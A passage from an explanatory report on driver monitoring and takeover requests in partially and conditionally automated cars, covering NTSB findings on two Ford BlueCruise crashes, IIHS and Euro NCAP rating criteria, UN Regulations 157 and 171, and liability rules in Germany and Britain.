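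A cumulative timer also needs a rule for when to reset. The NTSB reports that Euro NCAP's criteria require the driver to look at the road for 2 seconds before the timer resets, ten times as long as Ford's system required. Two seconds gives a driver a better chance of noticing that a car ahead is stationary, but doesn't guarantee that the driver will understand the scene.

Adding up short glances away from the road might not have prevented the San Antonio crash. The driver's last alert came 8 seconds before impact, so a timer reset at that point could not have reached 10 seconds. A system that stayed on alert until he had watched the road for a few seconds would have had a better chance. The NTSB has recommended that Ford warn drivers about accumulated short glances, and time its first and later alerts to minimize how long drivers look away from the road.

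### A phone in line with the road

The Philadelphia driver probably had a phone at the top of the steering wheel, and the NTSB wanted to know whether Ford's camera could have detected that she was looking at the phone. In November 2024, investigators tested a parked car of the same model at a Ford site in Dearborn, Michigan. They adjusted a stand-in driver's position to match the image that the crashed car had saved. He then looked at a series of marked points while investigators read on a screen how the system classified his gaze.

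When the man looked at the top of the steering wheel without a phone there, the software classified his gaze as directed at the instruments. When he held a phone there, upright or sideways, and looked at it, the software classified his gaze as directed at the windscreen. The camera was on the steering column, below the phone and facing him, so it could not capture what was between him and the windscreen. The software could estimate the direction of his gaze but not whether he was looking at something 50 centimetres or 50 metres away.

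The test involved one man in a parked car, and he was 3 inches (8 cm) taller than the Philadelphia driver. It shows that the system can make this mistake, but not how often it does so on the road. It also doesn't show that the Philadelphia driver was reading her phone. The NTSB concluded only that she could have used it in a distracting way without getting an alert.

Better gaze tracking alone might not solve this problem, because the system already measured the direction of the driver's gaze roughly correctly. A camera mounted elsewhere in the cabin could detect the phone itself. The NTSB has asked Ford to distinguish real looks at the road from looks at objects held in the same line of sight. It still considers Ford's combination of gaze and steering-wheel monitoring an improvement on systems that use steering-wheel torque alone.

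### A month of reminders in a Tesla

Mueller and colleagues studied how drivers respond to attention warnings over time. They lent a 2020 Model 3 for a month to each of 14 people, 12 of them men, who had never used partial automation. The drivers covered 12,161 miles (about 19,600 km) with Autopilot on and received 3,858 warnings, or about one every 3 miles. Analysts coded the drivers' hands, gaze and activities from 10 seconds before each warning to 10 seconds after it.

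Drivers stopped 98% of the warnings at the first stage, usually within about 3 seconds. Another 72 warnings escalated, and 16 of those ended in a lockout. One driver accounted for 12 of the 16 lockouts.

| | Week 1 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|
| First-stage warnings per 1,000 miles | 262 | 331 |
| Escalated warnings per 1,000 miles | 4.2 | 1.5 |
| Lockouts | 9 | 1 |
| Share of warnings that began with a hand on the wheel | 80% | 43% |

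The rate of first-stage warnings rose by 26% and the rate of escalated warnings fell by 64%, both statistically significant changes. Drivers had therefore learned to respond before the warnings became unpleasant, but not to avoid triggering them. They also spent more time on other activities and looked away from the road more often around the warnings as the weeks passed. According to IIHS, they took their hands off the wheel again sooner after each warning.

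Mueller and colleagues had expected something like this. In earlier research, people quickly learned roughly how long they had before a reminder would start. Regular users of partial automation also said they found reminders only mildly annoying but strongly disliked lockouts. A driver who wants to avoid a lockout but doesn't mind a reminder has reason to respond promptly and then go back to the phone. David Harkey, the president of IIHS, blames the system for training people to think that "paying attention means nudging the steering wheel every few seconds".

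The results also show that warnings can change behaviour. If drivers can learn the rules of a system that checks for force on the wheel, they may also adapt to one that requires them to watch the road. A short lapse is usually less dangerous than a long one, so the fall in escalated warnings may have been a gain in safety. That gain could be outweighed if short lapses become so frequent that the driver never regains awareness of the surrounding traffic between them.

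The study can't show which effect was larger, because it did not count crashes or compare Autopilot with a version that gave no reminders. The footage was unusable for coding gaze in about a third of the first-stage warnings and more than half of the escalated ones. With only 14 drivers, a few people could also have strongly influenced the results. The monitoring is dated, because Autopilot did not use the cabin camera to judge attention at the time.

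Drivers of other cars also learn to satisfy a monitoring system without paying attention, and some deliberately defeat it. Carmakers can make this harder by using several kinds of sensor and by changing the system when they find a weakness.

### Letting the driver share the steering

Carmakers can also give drivers more reason to keep steering. Some cars have cooperative steering, which means the automatic steering continues to help when the driver moves slightly to one side of the lane, for example to keep away from a lorry. In other cars, the same movement switches the automatic steering off, and the driver may have to turn it back on.

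IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* (2024) describes an online survey of 1,260 owners who regularly used partial automation. Ford's BlueCruise and Nissan's ProPILOT Assist allowed cooperative steering, while General Motors' Super Cruise and Tesla's Autopilot did not. The owners watched videos filmed from the driver's viewpoint in a car made by the same company as their own, and said what they would do.

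Owners in both groups gave similar answers about keeping their hands on the wheel on an empty road, but their answers differed when the car in the video was about to pass a pickup towing a trailer close to the lane line. Owners of cars with cooperative steering were then 40% less likely than the others to say they would keep their hands off the wheel, and 48% less likely if the pickup had been weaving. They were also 26% to 29% more likely to say they would steer to one side.

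These are stated intentions, and people may behave differently in traffic. Each group also contained only two brands, so the difference could reflect the people who buy those cars or the way each company presents its system. But each group included one hands-free system and one that required hands on the wheel, so the comparison is not simply between hands-free systems and the others.

The suggested explanation is that if steering switches the system off, a driver who wants to keep using it has a reason not to steer. Most owners in both groups believed that their own system allowed shared steering, so those with Super Cruise or Autopilot were often wrong. Cooperative steering would remove this source of mode confusion.

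### What safety organisations ask for

IIHS used its research to create a rating scheme for Level 2 systems. Its *Safeguards For Partial Driving Automation Test Protocol and Rating Guidelines* (2024) states that a car should monitor the driver's head, eyes and hands, and issue an alert within 15 seconds if the driver looks down or has no free hand. The hand requirement also applies to hands-free systems, because a driver holding a phone in both hands can't steer immediately.

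The scheme covers the design of the automation as well:

- The driver should start or confirm every lane change.
- After a stop in traffic, the car should not set off again by itself if the driver is looking away or the stop has been long.
- The system should allow cooperative steering.
- It should not work if the driver has unfastened the seat belt or switched off emergency braking or lane departure prevention.

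A car collects demerits in each category, and one that does not monitor the driver at all gets a "poor" overall rating. Testers repeat most tests three times and count the worst result.

A single score can hide important differences, as the BlueCruise version in the two crashes shows. Judging by the NTSB's description, its 5-second alert was well inside the 15-second limit, and it allowed cooperative steering. But its hands-free mode did not check whether the driver's hands were occupied, and it worked even with emergency braking switched off. IIHS tests in daylight on straight roads, whereas both Fords crashed at night. The published criteria include no test for accumulated short glances, the weakness that mattered in San Antonio.

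Euro NCAP has stricter timing. Its rating is voluntary, as ETSC's *Euro NCAP* (2026) notes, but a good result helps sell cars. Auto Express' *Euro NCAP car crash safety ratings get major four pronged shake* reports that alerts for distraction and drowsiness were worth two points before this year. Driver monitoring is now worth 25 points under a new scoring scheme.

To earn full points, a car must detect a single look away of 3 to 4 seconds, the accumulated glances, and phone use in several positions. However, for a phone held in view of the windscreen, Euro NCAP excludes the area directly in front of the driver. A car could therefore earn full points even if it couldn't detect a phone in nearly the same place as in the NTSB's test.

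The protocol also awards points if the car, within 1 second of the driver looking away, sets its collision warning or emergency braking to react at least 0.2 seconds earlier. The driver may never notice this change. The car can also earn these points when the driver looks at a mirror, but it doesn't need to give a warning then, since drivers have to check their mirrors.

A gain of 0.2 seconds lets a car travelling at 120 km/h start braking 6.7 metres sooner. With emergency braking at 8 m/s², that is just enough to stop a car that would otherwise have hit an obstacle at 37 km/h. The benefit shrinks at higher impact speeds, and a car that would have hit the obstacle at 100 km/h still hits it at about 93 km/h. There is no benefit if the sensors never identify the obstacle.

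### Tesla's recall and the phone

In December 2023, Tesla recalled cars with Autopilot to try to strengthen their monitoring of drivers. A software update made the visual alerts more prominent and added checks when drivers switched on automatic steering away from motorways. Drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention could temporarily lose access to the feature.

NHTSA opened its follow-up inquiry in April 2024 partly because updated cars were still crashing. Those crashes do not prove that the update failed, since it might have prevented others. But owners also had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse it, so that part was least likely to protect the drivers who most wanted to avoid it.

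Tesla signalled a more relaxed approach to phones in December 2025, when its chief executive, Elon Musk, wrote on X that Full Self-Driving would allow texting, depending on the surrounding traffic. His post is weak evidence of how the software treats phones in practice. Fewer warnings in light traffic would annoy drivers less, but drivers find it hardest to stay vigilant on long, quiet stretches.

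### The cost of stricter monitoring

A stricter monitor catches more lapses but also interrupts more drivers who are paying attention. Suppose a car assesses its driver 1,000 times, and the driver is distracted in 20 of those assessments. The monitor detects 90% of the distractions and wrongly reports one in 3% of the other cases. It will issue 18 correct alerts and about 29 false ones. Although the monitor is right about 97% of the time, more than 60% of its alerts are false.

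The best evidence here on how drivers react to monitoring is a survey of 3,475 Subaru owners, *Subaru drivers’ experiences with the DriverFocus driver monitoring system* (Cox, Teoh and Cicchino, 2025). Their cars have a camera that monitors the driver even when the driver is steering, so the results don't measure supervision of a Level 2 system. Of these owners, 70% said they would want the system again, and only 4% had switched it off in their personal settings. The most common reason was too many alerts, followed by annoyance.

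Many owners reported false alarms, but some of those alerts were probably correct. 37% of drivers said they were looking at or adjusting the navigation, radio or climate controls when they got an alert they considered false. Another common answer was changing lanes. The system pauses distraction alerts while the turn signal is on, so some of those drivers may have changed lanes without signalling. Cox and colleagues suggest that explaining which behaviours trigger an alert could make drivers more willing to accept it.

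The survey probably gives too favourable a picture. Only 1.7% of the owners Subaru invited completed it, and most were over 60. Just 9% thought the system had failed to alert them when it could have, but a distracted driver may not notice a missed alert. Another figure, the 19% who believed an alert had helped them avoid a crash, rests on a belief nobody could check.

Euro NCAP tries to limit the annoyance while keeping the monitoring. It lets a car stop issuing distraction warnings for the rest of the trip once the driver has acknowledged the first one, provided the car also adjusts its safety systems. This may suit an attentive driver who keeps getting false alarms, but it also removes the prompt for a driver who is often distracted. Under its *Driver Monitoring Test Procedure* (2026), Euro NCAP may also withhold points if a road test reveals serious problems with driver acceptance.

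Monitoring systems could also make more errors with some people than with others. Euro NCAP therefore requires carmakers to show that their systems work for people of different ages, heights, skin tones and eye shapes, and in both darkness and bright sun. If dark sunglasses stop the camera from working, the car must tell the driver.

*Privacy* is a separate objection that better accuracy would not remove. Subaru's camera can recognise individual drivers, and Ford's saves a picture of the driver when a crash triggers the recorder. Investigators in both Ford cases relied on such records. Processing images inside the car and deleting them quickly would protect drivers' privacy, but the NTSB wants cars to record more about alerts and automation so that crashes are easier to explain. Carmakers could meet much of that need by storing the times of alerts without keeping hours of video.

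These drawbacks matter for how a monitor is designed, but most of them are small next to a fatal crash. A rule that resets the timer after a 0.2-second look at the road is hard to defend on any of these grounds, because requiring a slightly longer look would not burden an attentive driver.

The harder limit is that no system on the market can determine what a driver is thinking, as Mueller and colleagues point out. If a driver is looking at a stopped car but expects the automation to brake, as happened on Volvo's test track, even a camera that tracks gaze perfectly would not trigger a warning.

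## Can a car avoid depending on a rushed takeover?

A car needs a rushed takeover less often if it can warn the driver earlier, allow extra time for a slow driver, or stop by itself when nobody responds. A company can also design the car so it never needs a driver. The first three measures require the software to detect a problem or a risk, so they do little about a silent failure in a Level 2 car.

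### Predicting a failure before it happens

Some takeovers are easy to foresee. A map shows where a motorway ends, so the car can issue a takeover request well before it gets there. Errors by the driving software are much harder to foresee when it detects nothing unusual about the road. Engineers can use recordings of moments when the software went wrong or a test driver stepped in to train a second program to recognise risky situations.

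*Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving* (2018) describes an early attempt to predict a car's driving errors. One model chose the car's speed and steering angle, and another learned to predict, 2 seconds ahead, when those choices would be wrong by more than a set threshold. The researchers then calculated how many failures the car would avoid if a person drove during the riskiest stretches, for example 25% of the time. They concluded that predicting a failure is easier than predicting the correct driving decision.

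However, 2 seconds is less than the average takeover time of 2.72 seconds. The calculation also leaves out the takeovers. A person who drives for a quarter of a trip in short stretches selected by the software would have to take over repeatedly.

A useful predictor must give enough warning, catch most failures and rarely raise a false alarm. The last requirement is very hard to meet because failures are rare. At 60 mph, a car that needs help once every 1,000 miles drives for almost 17 hours between failures. A program that assesses the risk every 10 seconds makes about 6,000 assessments in that time. The figures in the table are for a program that catches 90% of failures.

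| False alarms per assessment | False alarms per 1,000 miles | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 60 | 1.5% |
| 0.1% | 6 | 13% |
| 0.01% | 0.6 | 60% |

With a false alarm rate of 1%, the driver would get roughly 60 unnecessary takeover requests for every real one. This ratio gets worse as the car improves, because real failures become rarer while false alarms continue.

Instead of requesting a takeover when a prediction is uncertain, the car could slow down, leave a larger gap to the vehicle ahead, or prompt a Level 2 driver to look up. A false alarm then causes only a few seconds of delay or a moment of annoyance, so more false alarms are acceptable.

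Like an uncertainty display, a predictor may miss the same hazards as the driving software. It can still help if it has learned that errors are common in low sun or around roadworks, because it can then identify high risk without detecting the particular error.

### Fitting the time budget to the driver

A driver holding a tablet needs longer to take over than one who is looking ahead, so any fixed time budget will be too short for some drivers and longer than necessary for others. Liang and colleagues propose that a Level 3 car should predict how long its driver will need and add a buffer:

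*time budget = predicted takeover time + buffer.*

The buffer gives the driver time to brake or steer properly after the first input, and allows for errors in the prediction. Across ten experiments, Liang and colleagues found an average takeover time of 2.65 seconds and an average buffer of 6.00 seconds, for a total time budget of 8.65 seconds.

These averages are based on the time budgets the research teams recommended, which were often just the longest they had tested, so the averages are not a safety standard. Where a team reported only a range of takeover times, Liang and colleagues used the midpoint. The individual buffers range from about 3.9 to 11.9 seconds. The longest comes from a single experiment at 60 km/h, and without it the average falls to about 5.3 seconds.

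The averages are also a poor guide to slow drivers. Someone who takes 6 seconds to respond would have less than 3 of the 8.65 seconds left. Li and colleagues, whose work the review describes, directly tested buffers of 3, 4, 5 and 6 seconds. Four seconds was the shortest that kept collisions within their limit. Testing is a better way to choose a buffer, although the answer depends on the traffic situations tested and on how many collisions the researchers will accept.

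#### Can the car predict how fast a driver will respond?

The car can use data on the traffic and on the driver's hands, feet, and gaze. Liang and colleagues consider sensors in the steering wheel and pedals well validated for this purpose. They describe gaze tracking as ready for use in one passage but still emerging in another. Heart-rate monitors and similar devices might reveal the driver's mental state, but movement easily disturbs their readings.

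*DeepTake* (2020) reports a system that classified drivers by whether they intended to take over (96% accuracy), how long they would need (93%) and how well they would do it (83%). The system used data from the vehicle, wearable sensors and a questionnaire completed before the drive, so an ordinary car would lack some of its inputs.

Overall accuracy also doesn't distinguish between overestimating and underestimating the time a driver needs to take over. An overestimate makes the car ask a little too early, but an underestimate may leave the driver without enough time. A carmaker should therefore judge such a system mainly by how often it underestimates.

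Even a perfect prediction of how long a driver needs to take over does not lengthen the time available, but the car can act on it before any hazard appears. A Level 3 car could slow down when its driver becomes deeply absorbed in something else, or ask the driver to put down the tablet. If the car detects a blocked lane 200 metres ahead, it has 6 seconds at 120 km/h and 9 seconds at 80 km/h. Drivers would probably find these interventions irritating, which may limit how far carmakers go.

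### When the car stops by itself

If the driver of a Level 3 car does not respond to a takeover request, the car performs a minimal risk manoeuvre. It switches on its hazard lights, slows down and stops, ideally on the hard shoulder. This protects a driver who cannot respond to a warning because they have fallen asleep or lost consciousness.

Under *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), the main international rule for Level 3 cars on motorways, the car should aim to brake no harder than 4 m/s² during the manoeuvre, except briefly or after a severe failure. Stopping from 130 km/h at that rate takes about 9 seconds and 163 metres. The car must choose the stopping place with the lowest achievable risk. A system may operate above 60 km/h only if it can change lanes during the manoeuvre.

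That requirement does not guarantee that the car will stop outside the traffic. The regulation allows it to stop in its own lane if the hard shoulder is missing or blocked, the next lane has no gap, or the failure has disabled the sensors needed for a lane change.

A car standing in a motorway lane is a serious hazard, as the San Antonio crash showed. A minimal risk manoeuvre that stops the car in its lane could therefore create the situation that Level 2 systems handle worst. Many drivers would see the hazard lights and steer around the car, but a driver relying on cruise control that does not respond to stationary vehicles at high speed might not.

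The car can reduce this danger by slowing gradually and moving over early. During a minimal risk manoeuvre, the regulation allows a lane change that makes a driver approaching from behind brake at up to 3.7 m/s², compared with 3.0 m/s² for an ordinary lane change. Briefly disturbing that driver is usually better than leaving a stopped car in the fast lane.

A manoeuvre meant to reduce risk can also increase it if the software misidentifies what has happened. In San Francisco in October 2023, a car with a human driver knocked a pedestrian into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise. The taxi hit her, stopped, and then started to pull over while she was underneath it, dragging her about 6 metres. The taxi was a Level 4 vehicle, but a Level 3 car must also determine when it is safe to move.

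These cases are a reason to design the manoeuvre carefully, not to leave it out. Without it, if nobody is able to drive, the car either continues with a fault or gives up control while still moving.

### Why Google stopped relying on the driver

In 2012, Google's self-driving project, now the company Waymo, lent employees from outside the project cars that drove themselves on the motorway part of their commutes. The employees had promised to watch the road at all times and knew cameras were recording them. Google later reported that one of them turned around while the car was travelling at 65 mph to search the back seat for a laptop to charge a phone.

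Google concluded that people come to trust the technology very quickly and then find it hard to switch in and out of driving. It stopped developing a car that relied on a supervising driver and focused on one that could do all the driving. Waymo now runs taxis with nobody behind the wheel.

The trial is weak evidence about drivers in general. It involved one company's employees using early software, and Google published anecdotes, not rates. It also had no comparison with other kinds of driver monitoring or training. But the drivers' behaviour fits the laboratory and road studies, and they behaved this way even though they had agreed to supervise and knew they were being filmed.

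Without a driver, the car must reach a safe state by itself after every reasonably foreseeable failure. A company can make this manageable by limiting where the car operates, fitting extra sensors and backup systems, and employing staff to provide remote guidance. Private buyers, however, usually want a car that works everywhere without a support centre. Removing the driver ends the reliance on a person who may not be watching, but silent failures are no less dangerous, since there is nobody on board to catch them.

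### The case for keeping a supervising driver

Carmakers have practical reasons for keeping the driver in charge. A supervised system can work on far more roads because it doesn't need to handle every situation by itself, and it can use cheaper equipment. The Level 3 systems that Mercedes-Benz and BMW have pulled back from worked only in narrow conditions.

Supporters of supervised automation argue that a person and a computer make different mistakes, so the two together should be safer than either alone, provided the driver keeps watching. The computer does not get tired or look at a phone, and the person can recognise an unusual situation that is new to the software. Carmakers can also use recordings from supervised cars to find errors and improve the software.

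The international rules for Level 2 partly reflect this reasoning. Traffic rules vary between countries, and a car may not be able to comply with all of them. *UN Regulation No 171* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2024) states that the driver's continued involvement "is deemed to compensate for this".

But the same document warns that a better system is likely to make drivers supervise it less over time, even to the point of confusing it with full automation. It also acknowledges that monitoring systems cannot directly assess whether a driver's mind is on the road. The manufacturers' argument is therefore stronger for systems that keep the driver involved, for example through shared steering, than for a hands-free system that drives for hours without needing help.

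### What the rules require of the car

Governments have written separate rules for the two levels and are still changing them. UN vehicle regulations bind only the countries that apply them, which include the EU members, Japan and South Korea, but not the United States or China.

| Rule | Applies to | Status | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 157 | Level 3 on motorways | In force; allows up to 130 km/h since January 2023 | Takeover request, then an automatic stop |
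| UN Regulation 171 | Level 2 | In force since September 2024; hands-free amendments since September 2025 | Supervision, warnings, then an automatic stop |
| EU distraction-warning rule | New cars at any level | Covers all new cars since July 2026 | Warning when the driver looks away too long |
| Chinese national standard | Level 2 | Under development in January 2026 | Draft includes monitoring of hands and gaze |
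| US federal rules | Level 2 | No performance standard | None specific to Level 2 |

#### The 10 seconds in the Level 3 rule

Regulation 157 calls a takeover request a "transition demand". When the car issues one, it must keep driving, and within 4 seconds the warning must become stronger and include a vibration or another signal that the driver can feel. If the driver does not respond, the car must perform a minimal risk manoeuvre, but it must wait at least 10 seconds after the request before starting. After a severe failure, such as the loss of the brakes, it may start at once.

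People sometimes take this to mean that a Level 3 driver always has 10 seconds before a hazard. That is roughly right only for events the car knows about in advance, such as a motorway exit. It must then issue the request early enough to wait for the driver and still stop before the event. If it keeps its speed for the full 10 seconds and then brakes at *a* = 4 m/s² from speed *v*, the least time budget is

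*T* = 10 + *v*/(2*a*).

| Speed | Distance before braking | Braking distance | Least time budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 km/h | 167 m | 35 m | 12.1 s |
| 100 km/h | 278 m | 96 m | 13.5 s |
| 130 km/h | 361 m | 163 m | 14.5 s |

These time budgets are longer than the 5 or 7 seconds in many experiments. But for events not known in advance, such as roadworks or a fallen load, the car does not have to request a takeover until it detects the problem, which may leave the driver much less than 10 seconds.

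The car must also be able to stop for a blocked lane without the driver's help, at any speed the system is allowed to operate at. A car travelling at 100 km/h that detects a closure 150 metres ahead would reach it in about 5.4 seconds at that speed, but can stop before it by braking at 2.6 m/s². If the car detects the closure in time, nobody's life should depend on how fast the driver reacts. The requirement offers much less protection if the software does not recognise that the lane is blocked.

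Regulation 157 is also meant to prevent a hasty or accidental takeover. After a takeover request, taking hold of the wheel ends the automation only if the car also confirms that the driver is attentive, for example by detecting that they are looking at the road or the mirrors. However, a driver can look at the road without understanding the situation. A driver who steers firmly can still take over at once. When the automation ends, the car must not drop into a Level 2 mode, which should reduce confusion about who is driving.

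The car must also check that the driver is available while the automation is on. It must have detected at least two signs of availability, such as blinking or deliberate movement, in the last 30 seconds. Otherwise it warns the driver, and if the warning continues for 15 seconds, it must issue a takeover request. In the slowest case, a driver who loses consciousness just after passing the checks could travel for 45 seconds before the car issues a request. At 130 km/h that is about 1.6 km, and the car has to drive safely by itself for that whole distance.

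#### Level 2 and hands-free driving

Regulation 171 sets no fixed warning time like the 10 seconds. A Level 2 car that detects it is approaching one of its limits must tell the driver with "appropriate lead time". The carmaker must also list the limits that the system cannot detect and persuade the approval authority that they do not make the system unsafe. The regulation therefore allows for some failures that will come without a warning, and relies on the driver to catch them.

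Most of its timings concern the driver's attention. Above 10 km/h, the car must respond to a driver who keeps looking away in these steps:

| Latest time after the driver looks away | Action by the car |
|---|---|
| 5 s | Asks the driver to look at the road |
| 8 s | Makes the request stronger, with a sound or vibration |
| 13 s | Tells the driver to take control immediately |
| 18 s | Starts to bring the car to a safe stop |

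At 130 km/h, a car travels about 650 metres in 18 seconds. These are upper limits, and carmakers may act sooner. Under the regulation, a 0.2-second look at the road can count as renewed attention, the same duration that reset the timer in the two Fords. But the regulation also requires the duration to be sufficient for the situation, and carmakers must deal with repeated short glances away. Whether a car would detect inattention in a driver like the one in San Antonio therefore depends on how the carmaker and the approval authority interpret these requirements.

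The original version of UN R171 required drivers to keep their hands on the wheel. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2024), a page on a site that tracks vehicle rules, the first major amendments let carmakers leave out requests to hold the wheel and let the car start some manoeuvres by itself. A United Nations notice (2025) made the amendments binding from 26 September 2025. Robotics and Automation News (2025) reported that BMW then became the first manufacturer in Germany to win approval for a hands-off system under the regulation.

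A second set of amendments would go further. In January 2026 a UN working party adopted a draft and sent it for a vote in June. According to the European Transport Safety Council's *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026), the amendments would let cars overtake and perform other manoeuvres without the driver's confirmation. Drivers could take their hands off the wheel on motorways, but would need to keep them on it elsewhere, including in cities. The council calls this technology risky.

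The driver has to judge any manoeuvre the car starts by itself. Regulation 171 requires the car to announce such a manoeuvre at least 3 seconds ahead "where possible". Three seconds gives an attentive driver a chance to stop a bad lane change, but it is very little time for someone who first has to look up and check the mirrors.

Some governments have questioned the pace of change. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADAS task force status report to GRVA* records that China's representative asked the working party in January whether there was evidence that the earlier versions were safe enough. Norway welcomed stronger driver monitoring but worried that the new features would bring Level 2 too close to automated driving. The leader of the drafting group replied that each set of amendments adds new uses rather than correcting safety problems in earlier versions. The working party's chair invited countries to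 submit safety data.

That reply leaves the question about evidence largely unanswered. Regulators were extending the hands-free rules before they had much data on how drivers behave under the existing ones, though this doesn't show that the rules are dangerous. A further proposal, described in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026), would allow hands-free driving at up to 130 km/h on "highway-like" roads. The working party amended it in May and sent it forward for a vote in November.

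#### Distraction warnings in every new European car

Since 7 July 2026, the EU has required every newly registered car and van to have a system that warns distracted drivers, according to Infostart's *Új szabályok élesedtek, nálunk is kötelezők lesznek ezek az eszközök* (2026). The system switches on automatically above 20 km/h and warns drivers who look away for more than 6 seconds, or 3.5 seconds above 50 km/h. The trade publication DIGITIMES describes cameras and other sensors in the cabin as essential to meeting the rule (Shu, *EU mandates driver distraction alerts in new cars*, 2026).

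The rule applies whether or not the car has any automation. Above 50 km/h, its limit is shorter than the 5 seconds that Regulation 171 allows a Level 2 driver, so for some glances a European driver may get the distraction warning first. But the rule only requires the car to warn the driver, not to slow down, and it doesn't apply to older cars.

#### China and the United States

China's industry ministry published a draft of a mandatory Level 2 standard in September 2025 and proposed to apply it from 2027. The draft would require cars to check both the driver's hands and gaze. At the UN meeting in January, China's representative said the country was still developing the standard and was following Regulation 171 closely.

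The United States has no federal performance standard for Level 2 systems. NHTSA can investigate defects and seek recalls, but a carmaker doesn't need approval before it sells a system. After the two Ford crashes, NTSB (2026) identified insufficient federal oversight as a safety issue. In letters dated 14 April, it made recommendations to the Department of Transportation, NHTSA and Ford:

- The department should issue guidelines on keeping drivers engaged, limiting misuse, and making Level 2 systems work alongside emergency braking. The guidelines should also cover maximum speeds that match what a system can handle.
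- NHTSA should require driver monitoring in Level 2 cars that catches repeated short glances and phones held in line with the road.
- NHTSA should require these cars to record alerts, faults and whether the automation was on, and to notify the manufacturer of serious crashes.
- Ford should allow BlueCruise to operate only when emergency braking is on, and should limit how far drivers can set it above the speed limit.

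The NTSB asked for replies within 90 days, but it cannot force anyone to act. In the same letters, it closed a 2017 recommendation on crash data and recorded the department's response as unacceptable. The new recommendations address weaknesses seen in the Ford crashes. The recommendation on maximum speeds seems especially useful because it would not depend on the driver noticing anything.

#### New rules for automated driving

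On 24 June 2026, a UN body adopted the first global rules for automated driving. The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) describes them as rules for fully autonomous vehicles and reports that they start in January 2027. Mondaq's *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* explains that they also cover Level 3.

Under these rules, a carmaker must use simulation, track tests and real-road driving to show that its system is at least as safe as a "competent and careful human driver". The system must also manage takeovers and fallback manoeuvres safely. The binding version, UN Regulation 185, is for countries that approve cars before sale. A parallel version covers the United States, China and Canada, but each must decide whether to make it national law. Neither version covers Level 2 systems.

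### Who is liable during and after a request?

At Level 2 the driver is responsible throughout, and Regulation 171 states that this responsibility does not move to the car. A court can still hold a carmaker partly liable, as the jury did in the Benavides case. At Level 3, who is responsible depends on national law, because Regulation 157 governs the vehicle and leaves the driver's duties to each country.

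Since 2017, German law has allowed drivers to turn away from the traffic while the automation is on, but they must stay alert enough to notice a request to take over. They must take over without undue delay when the system signals them to, or when it is obvious that the system can no longer work properly. The law doesn't define the delay in seconds.

The answer in Germany therefore changes over the course of a takeover:

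| Stage | Position of the driver | Who else may be liable |
|---|---|---|
| Before a request | Not at fault merely for looking away | The vehicle's keeper, and the manufacturer if a defect caused the crash |
| After a request, before takeover | At fault if they delay without good reason | The same |
| After takeover | Responsible as in ordinary driving | The keeper, and the manufacturer if a defect contributed |

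The keeper, usually the owner, is liable to victims even when not at fault. In practice, the keeper's compulsory insurance pays the victims first. The insurer can then try to recover the money from the manufacturer if the system was defective.

Great Britain separates compensation from criminal responsibility. The Vehicle Certification Agency's *Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) and Listing of Self-Driving Vehicles* describes Level 3 systems approved under Regulation 157 as driving instead of the human on motorway-type roads. If a car on the government's list of self-driving vehicles causes a crash while driving itself, its insurer must compensate the victims and may then claim against whoever was at fault. A 2024 law, which the government plans to fully implement in 2027, will also protect the person in the driver's seat from prosecution for how the car drives. That protection will end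 when the time allowed for a takeover runs out, even if the person has not touched the controls.

A fixed deadline is easier for drivers to understand than "undue delay", but it can be unfair to someone who takes over in the last second before a crash that the car's earlier driving made unavoidable. Courts will need to know what the car's planning software did before the takeover request as well as how quickly the driver responded. The recorder that Regulation 157 requires is designed to show who was in control and when, but it may show much less about why the car was in the wrong lane or travelling too fast when it requested the takeover.

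## Is driving with partial automation safer than driving without it?

According to Tesla, its cars had about half as many serious crashes per mile in 2025 with Full Self-Driving on as when people drove them manually on similar roads. Insurance data for other makes show no clear benefit from partial automation beyond that from emergency braking and similar features. Both findings concern Level 2 systems, and neither shows how the automation itself affects crash risk.

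The manufacturers' best argument is that safety should be judged by crashes. Studies of glances and phone use measure attention, whereas a crash rate already includes every crash that inattention helped to cause. If drivers look away more often but crash less, partial automation is still a net benefit. A computer also keeps a car in its lane as steadily in the fifth hour of a trip as in the first.

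Critics reply that the safety benefit comes from other features. Automatic emergency braking works while a person is steering, so it gives that person little reason to stop watching the road. In a statement on its insurance and crash research, IIHS concludes there is little evidence that partial automation prevents crashes.

### Fewer errors, less attention

Electrek's *Tesla's own AI trainers don't trust 'Full Self-Driving' or its safety stats* argues that Full Self-Driving makes far fewer mistakes than it did a year ago, and that this makes it more dangerous because drivers become complacent. Whether that is right depends on two numbers:

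*crashes per mile from system errors = errors per mile × share the driver fails to catch*.

Suppose a car makes 10 errors per million miles that would each end in a crash if nobody stepped in, and its driver misses 2% of them. An update then cuts these errors to one per million miles.

| | Errors per million miles | Share missed | Crashes per million miles from system errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 10 | 2% | 0.20 |
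| After, equally attentive driver | 1 | 2% | 0.02 |
| After, less attentive driver | 1 | 10% | 0.10 |
| After, much less attentive driver | 1 | 30% | 0.30 |

Although errors fall tenfold, crashes only halve if the share of errors that drivers miss rises to 10%. Crashes stay the same if that share rises to 20%, and increase by half if it rises to 30%.

The formula leaves out the human errors that automation prevents, such as drifting out of the lane while drowsy. If people driving by hand have *h* crashes per million miles and the automation prevents a share *p* of them, the total with the system on is

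*errors × share missed + h × (1 − p)*.

For example, if *h* = 0.20 and *p* = 60%, other causes still lead to 0.08 crashes per million miles. The updated car's total crash rate is 0.18 if drivers miss 10% of its errors, slightly below the 0.20 for manual driving, and 0.38 if they miss 30%. It is safer than manual driving as long as drivers miss less than 12% of its errors.

Nobody has published a reliable figure for the share of automation errors that drivers miss on real roads. In the Volvo test-track experiments, 28% of drivers hit the object, but they had only 3 seconds to react, and many real errors allow more time. In the Boston field trial, the Volvo drivers who used Pilot Assist most were distracted about twice as much with it on. If the share of errors missed also only doubled, a tenfold fall in errors would still cut these crashes by 80%. Electrek's warning could therefore come true,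 but only with a very large loss of attention.

### Insurance claims and police reports

The Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI), an affiliate of IIHS, compares insurance claims for cars with and without particular features. The figures below cover claims for damage to other people's property. The Nissan figures come from Hagerty's *Research Offers Little Evidence That Partial Automation Prevents Crashes*, and the BMW and Mini figures come from CleanTechnica (2024).

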